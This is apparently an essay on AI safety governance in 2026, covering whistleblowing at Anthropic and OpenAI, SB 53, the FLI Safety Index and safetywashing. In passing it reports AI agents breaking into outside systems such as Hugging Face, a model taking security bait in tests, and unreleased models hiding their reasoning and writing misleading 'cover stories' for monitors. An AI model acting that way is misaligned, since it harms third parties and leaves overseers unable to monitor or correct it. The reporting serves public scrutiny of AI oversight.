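Two of Anthropic's senior researchers publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger agreed that the danger was real. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He added that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Nolan also notes that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July calling for ways to slow automated AI development.

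Anthropic officially replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It cited its dangerous-capability tests and Responsible Scaling Policy, and said it supported a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases.

Dario Amodei responded more warmly, telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (reported in Mint's *'World has to work together...'*). He said that Coxon regarded Anthropic as the most responsible company and was criticising the speed of the whole industry. That is a generous reading of the post, which said, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

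On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access and to let them report on incidents, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). If Anthropic keeps that promise, the public will depend less on employees risking their careers to disclose incidents.

Anthropic responded well, but the case was fairly easy. Coxon revealed no secrets, and his general warning was close to what the chief executive already believed. A researcher would find it much harder to announce that a specific Claude model due for release the following week had failed a specific test.

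By November Coxon was no longer sure he had been right to leave. He told the Stanford audience that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back. Researchers who stay can object to every new model instead of drawing attention once by resigning, but their objections only help if someone with authority listens.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

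About a month after Coxon resigned, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The three made their case public on 8 October 2026, the week after their dismissal, and OpenAI gave its reasons the next day.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak described a meeting in which OpenAI's head of safety said the company no longer trusted Korbak, and a guard then escorted the researcher from the building. The only reason OpenAI gave was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job".

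Korbak, who had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, suspects a different motive. Balesni was working with other companies to preserve that ability, and said OpenAI had objected to too much contact with outside safety organisations. Balesni took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it. In their joint letter, the researchers said Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

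OpenAI says that its investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. In its full statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company says the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. It praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

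Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may also have enforced it more harshly because they were troublesome. OpenAI can reasonably keep the sensitive material private, but that doesn't explain why it gave Korbak no written reasons. An independent lawyer could read the evidence and publish a short finding without revealing secrets.

In a similar, earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov of the Superalignment team in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said the leak was a planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing sensitive details. He had previously received a formal warning for sending board members a memo about OpenAI's weak security, and he said OpenAI named the memo as a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that he was dismissed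 for raising these concerns. The two disputes give OpenAI's researchers a reason to hesitate before contacting outsiders or the board, though they do not prove that the company retaliates.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The company signed an agreement with METR in November, so the worst of that fear has not come true. But its restrictions on outside evaluators' conversations with staff fit the three researchers' other worry, that people at OpenAI would become afraid to speak.

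### Protections, from weakest to strongest

The weakest protection is an internal reporting line, such as a manager, a hotline or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. It is fast and suits the great majority of problems, because nobody wants to hide them. It works badly when the person who receives the report is responsible for the problem or wants a launch to go ahead.

A published whistleblowing policy is somewhat better, because staff can see in advance who will investigate, and outsiders can hold the company to what it wrote. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, it did so only after the scandal over its exit agreements, and the following summer it was still the only leading developer to have published one in full. But a policy against retaliation does not help much if the company decides what counts as retaliation, as the October dispute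 shows.

Direct access to the board lets employees bypass management. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators who reviewed Altman's removal. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, Korbak, Balesni and Wang addressed their letter to board members, the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, but they had already lost their jobs. OpenAI's research leaders gave the public response. Board access would be safer if directors had their own lawyer to receive reports, and if the company needed the directors' approval to discipline a safety researcher who had recently made a report.

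Legal protection is the strongest kind, because a court can overrule the company. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the report is true.

The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role with the power to investigate. The table applies these rules to some likely cases.

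| Who speaks, and to whom | Does SB 53 protect them? |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells the attorney general that the company hid a test showing its model could help build a biological weapon | Yes |
| The same researcher tells a journalist | No |
| The same researcher tells an outside evaluator such as METR | Probably not |
| A pretraining researcher with no safety duties, as Coxon was, tells the attorney general | Probably not, though older Californian law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities |

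SB 53 makes it easier for a dismissed researcher to win a lawsuit over the dismissal. The researcher has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for legitimate reasons. In a case like Korbak's, the conversations with METR would probably not count as protected reports, but earlier warnings to managers about monitoring might. OpenAI would then have to show a court the evidence it has kept private.

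SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on it, and pass reports and responses to officers and directors at least every quarter. A worried researcher may still find it hard to judge whether a danger is "specific and substantial" enough. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, go further by protecting some public disclosures, such as those made after the authorities have failed to act.

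### What a company may keep secret

Developers do have secrets worth protecting. Criminals could exploit a description of an unrepaired flaw, a terrorist could use instructions for getting round a filter on dangerous biological information, and a less careful competitor could use a stolen training method. An employee who removes the details that seem sensitive may misjudge what a rival could learn from the rest. OpenAI is therefore right that it cannot let each researcher decide alone what to share.

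The public needs to know when a model has escaped from a test, when managers have overruled the people who wanted to stop a launch, and when a published safety claim is false. A company can usually disclose these facts without giving details that would help an attacker, and the public rarely needs those details. The company has a much weaker case for secrecy when the information would mainly embarrass it or lower its share price.

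The best way to handle most conflicts is to match the audience to the material. A regulator or the board's lawyer can see nearly everything, an outside evaluator under contract can see what the evaluation requires, and the public can get the conclusion. Researchers need written rules on what they may share with evaluators. When the rules are unclear, the company should answer researchers' questions by a short deadline, and any question it misses should go to the board. Researchers should still be able to go public as a last resort, because otherwise someone who has tried every private route may have to watch a dangerous release go ahead.

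### Signs of a healthy channel

The clearest sign that an internal reporting channel works is that staff use it and the company acts on what they report. A board should know how many safety reports arrived in the past year, how long staff waited for a first response and how many reports changed a decision. It should be suspicious if a company with thousands of employees receives none, since staff are more likely to distrust the channel than to have nothing to report. Many reports followed by no changes would also be a bad sign.

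It also helps to look at what happened to people who made reports. If most of them leave or move to minor projects within a year, their colleagues will notice. A company can publish yearly totals and describe one or two cases anonymously, such as a launch it delayed because an engineer found a gap in the tests. Directors can check the totals by interviewing every departing safety researcher without a manager present and asking what they chose not to report.

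## Judging whether these bodies lower the risk

A safety team can be well staffed and have a working reporting channel without reducing the risk of extinction. Outsiders can fairly easily count a team's inputs (people and money) and its outputs (papers, tools and tests). It is much harder for them to observe its effects, that is, whether a developer changed, delayed or withheld a model because of something a researcher found.

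Only the effects of safety work bear directly on extinction risk. A good paper on models that hide their aims makes such a model safer only if a developer then trains or handles it differently. Staff, money and papers are worth counting because effects are unlikely without them, but all three could double without making anyone safer.

### Why effects are hard to observe

Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can compare how often it happens with and without safety teams. The best substitute is to look at a developer's decisions and ask what it would otherwise have done, which outsiders rarely know. For example, Anthropic may have given up less than it appeared to when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Logan Graham of Anthropic said that the company had never formally planned to make that version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos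 model due to hacking risks* (2026).

In August Anthropic described an internal "Model 2", apparently stronger than Mythos, that it had no plans to release. The company told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, so Model 2 was probably not withheld for safety. Anthropic's staff still used it heavily for coding and generating data.

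Safety researchers also have to prove a negative. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that alignment researchers have to show that there are things nobody can make a system do, whereas most AI researchers show what a system can do. If a model behaves well in 99.9 percent of tests, the failures in the other 0.1 percent are more informative than the successes.

OpenAI's work on Astra is the best recent example of an effect that outsiders can see. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and changed how Astra behaves. To test the change, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in and left nearby security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the bait in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

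OpenAI designed and ran that test itself, and a model may avoid a trap only because it recognises it. Still, a dated pause and a measured change in behaviour are much better evidence than a headcount. But the pause followed a public embarrassment as well as worrying results from OpenAI's own tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the safety staff could have secured it without the embarrassment.

### What the Safety Index measures

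The Future of Life Institute's index is the best-known attempt to grade developers on safety. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The evidence came from public documents up to 3 June and the institute's survey of the companies.

Seven outside experts then gave letter grades. Each graded only domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. It used the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0.

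| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

One passage in the index gives OpenAI a C+, since its score is only just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

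To grade companies on existential safety, reviewers considered their strategy for extreme risks, monitoring of models in internal use, published research and support for outside researchers. The top three companies did better than the rest because of their research and support for outside researchers, so even the D+ grades rest mainly on these outputs. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three.

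The overall grade is a poor guide to extinction risk, because existential safety counts for only a sixth of it. If existential safety counted for half, Anthropic's score would fall from 2.66 to about 2.1, roughly a C.

The index also depends on what companies choose to disclose. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Relying on disclosure probably helps Anthropic, which publishes a lot. The evidence predates the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra pause. The institute keeps each of the seven reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed.

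The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is not neutral either, because it campaigns on AI risk. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The 37 indicators include whether a company endorsed such a ban and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics. Some of the reviewers are campaigners too. David Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation.

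These biases probably lower all the companies' grades more than they change the ranking, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the letter grades. Reviewers with different politics might have given Anthropic a B, but they are very unlikely to have ranked Mistral above it. The institute also publishes its evidence, so readers who distrust the panel can grade the companies themselves.

### Does safety research make models more capable?

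Critics object that a lot of safety research is really product development. A model that follows instructions better is safer in one sense, but it is also more useful and sells better. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that developers cannot make good use of systems they cannot control, so problems with alignment may be holding back AI progress. If so, researchers who solve those problems will also speed up AI progress.

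In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested part of this objection by asking whether safety benchmarks measured anything besides general ability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation among the models.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score lower on the safety benchmark.

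| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| It gives the kind of answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| It resists jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31% |
| It doesn't just tell users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
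| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They think some researchers do the same to win grants, and that people tend to accept anything from a famous safety team as safety research. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, so this criticism came from inside the field.

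The study used models that are now very old, and it covered benchmarks rather than safety research as a whole. But later work gives more reasons for doubt. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often ranked models quite differently. One social bias benchmark correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with other bias benchmarks, and it is often the only bias benchmark companies report for a new model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that the field overlooks methods safety engineers have developed over decades.

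A rising safety score therefore means little unless the developer can show what the benchmark measures. But the best reply to the objection also comes from *Safetywashing*, which found that more capable models flattered users more and knew more about biological weapons. Developers can't expect larger models to fix these faults, so somebody has to work on them, and that work can reduce risk even if it also makes the product more pleasant to use.

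A related worry is that a perfectly obedient model would also obey a terrorist. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) accepts that some alignment techniques may make catastrophic misuse more likely, but argues that this alone does not justify giving up on alignment. It recommends that technical papers include a short assessment of how malicious people could use the technique, which would take researchers very little effort.

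### Do safety teams make a dangerous race look responsible?

A company that employs well-known safety researchers can reassure regulators, customers and recruits while it builds increasingly powerful models. Within two weeks in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026), but every company in the race can use that excuse.

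The developers reply that the race would continue without them, with fewer people checking the models. They also argue that taking part helps, because safety research needs frontier models and good practice spreads to rivals.

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described an early example of the research Anthropic had in mind. In 2023 Evan Hubinger was planning a version of Claude with a secret goal, to say "paperclip" as often as possible, to see whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan warned the deception might disappear in training. Hubinger agreed but said researchers might then wonder whether they had tried hard enough to produce it. Testing a weak model can't settle that question, because the model may be too incompetent to deceive anyone well.

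This argument is partly right, because some faults appear or grow as models become more capable. But researchers can study a frontier model without working for a company that competes to build the next one, as embedded evaluators do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing reduces the time for safety research at every level of ability. If competition doubles the pace, a generation of models that would have led the field for a year is overtaken after six months. Safety teams would then need twice as many researchers to do the same amount of work, and some experiments can't be rushed. The need for frontier models is therefore a good reason for existing developers to employ safety researchers, but a weak reason to found another developer.

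Events in August 2026 somewhat support the claim that good practice spreads. On 14 August Anthropic said that the safeguards in its risk report made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI announced a pause four days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by 2 September Anthropic had also paused training and, like OpenAI, had asked METR to review its incidents.

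Some people in the industry credited the Pacing the Frontier letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed. But both companies' agents had also broken into outside systems, so Anthropic may have been reacting to its own problems rather than following OpenAI. One person familiar with the companies told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in had started a broader shift in thinking about how to scale safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

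Bad practice also spreads, as the weakened promises to pause showed. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in the safety index and stopped answering the survey. Easy practices, such as publishing a framework, seem to spread fairly well. Practices that could lose a company a contract or its lead spread much less, and the two training pauses are the main exception.

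### Do the warnings serve marketing and lobbying?

*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, September 2026), an Associated Press report, examines what the companies might gain from their warnings. Both were preparing to sell shares, and US elections were approaching. Experts and former government evaluators thought the companies wanted public favour and a say in the rules that would apply to them. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers such as military AI, which already kills people. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

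The suspicion that AI companies use safety warnings as publicity predates the current companies' share sales. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it could write convincing fake news. According to The Decoder, some researchers thought this wise and others called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, after the feared harm had not appeared. Nobody can say whether the delay prevented any harm, partly because similar models had become available by then.

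A company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it, and people with much less to gain, including Hinton, Bengio and Jacob Coxon, give similar warnings. It is more useful to ask what a company gives up because of its warnings than whether it profits from them. A two-week training pause is expensive, unlike an essay about extinction, which costs almost nothing and serves as advertising.

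Lobbying records are also evidence of a company's sincerity, because a sincere company should accept rules that bind it. Anthropic looks better than OpenAI on this test. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said Anthropic's engagement on regulation was generally positive, but criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53 and backtracking on legislation in Illinois within a month. Commercial motives probably explain the timing and tone of many warnings, but not why so many people without those motives agree with them.

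### Is there enough time?

Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that building superintelligence with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong". People who agree with Scher think safety teams cannot finish their work before AI becomes too powerful to control, so they want development to stop.

Some staff at the leading companies have reached a similar conclusion. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described the debates and said that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the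 people monitoring them.

Some of the employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It added that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

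The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are a small fraction of the two companies' thousands of employees. But the companies did not deny the account in their published replies, and it fits what their leaders say publicly. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead quoted Dario Amodei's warning that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

Anthropic is right about internal use. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, and a model that helps design its successor can do harm without being released to customers. If companies keep their best models to themselves, outsiders will also be less likely to notice problems.

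Developers usually answer calls to stop by saying that no company can slow the race alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes their appeals to governments and rivals to impose restraint. Their argument explains why they continue, but it doesn't show that safety research will succeed in time.

A better reply is that a halt would need safety research too. Governments would need tests to decide which systems to ban and when development could safely resume, and a pause is most useful if researchers use it to solve the safety problem. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay.

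This argument supports the research but not the current speed of development. If alignment needs ten more years and superintelligence arrives in three, a safety team will mainly be useful for evidence that persuades people to slow down. As *Against racing to AGI* points out, tests that reveal a dangerous model are worth much less if nobody can hold it back.

### A one-page checklist

The checklist starts with effects because they matter most. METR has no frontier model of its own, so its effects depend on whether developers act on its findings.

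| Question | OpenAI's safety staff | METR |
|---|---|---|
| What did its work change, delay or stop in the past year? | A two-week training pause, a large run on hold until 28 August, and GPT-6.1 Astra held back | OpenAI says it fixed the monitoring flaws that METR and Redwood found |
| Has an outsider confirmed that the change worked? | Not for the monitoring fixes | No |
| Does it study faults that may get worse as models improve? | Yes, including scheming | Yes, including agents that run without permission |
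| Does it publish its resources? | No staff total or share of compute | Staff and accounts, but not each donor's share |
| Who can overrule it or cut it off? | The chief executive, though a board committee can overrule that decision | Its board, and developers can withdraw access |
| Who pays for it? | The company it is supposed to restrain | Mostly donors, though developers give it free use of their models |
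| What unwelcome finding has it published? | Astra's "Critical" rating for hacking | Its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report |
| Can its people speak freely? | Doubtful, after three dismissals in October | Partly, since it could not reveal what OpenAI had removed from a summary |

OpenAI does well on effects but badly on openness. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging evidence, because the company cited the model's own behaviour and had not been forced into the decision by a public scandal over that model.

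METR is more open about its resources and less dependent on any one developer, but there is little evidence that its work has changed the models. It has had clearer success in getting access; Anthropic, for example, gave six METR researchers the same level of access as employees. METR could improve its record on both access and effect by returning to OpenAI to test the monitoring fixes, if OpenAI let it publish the result.
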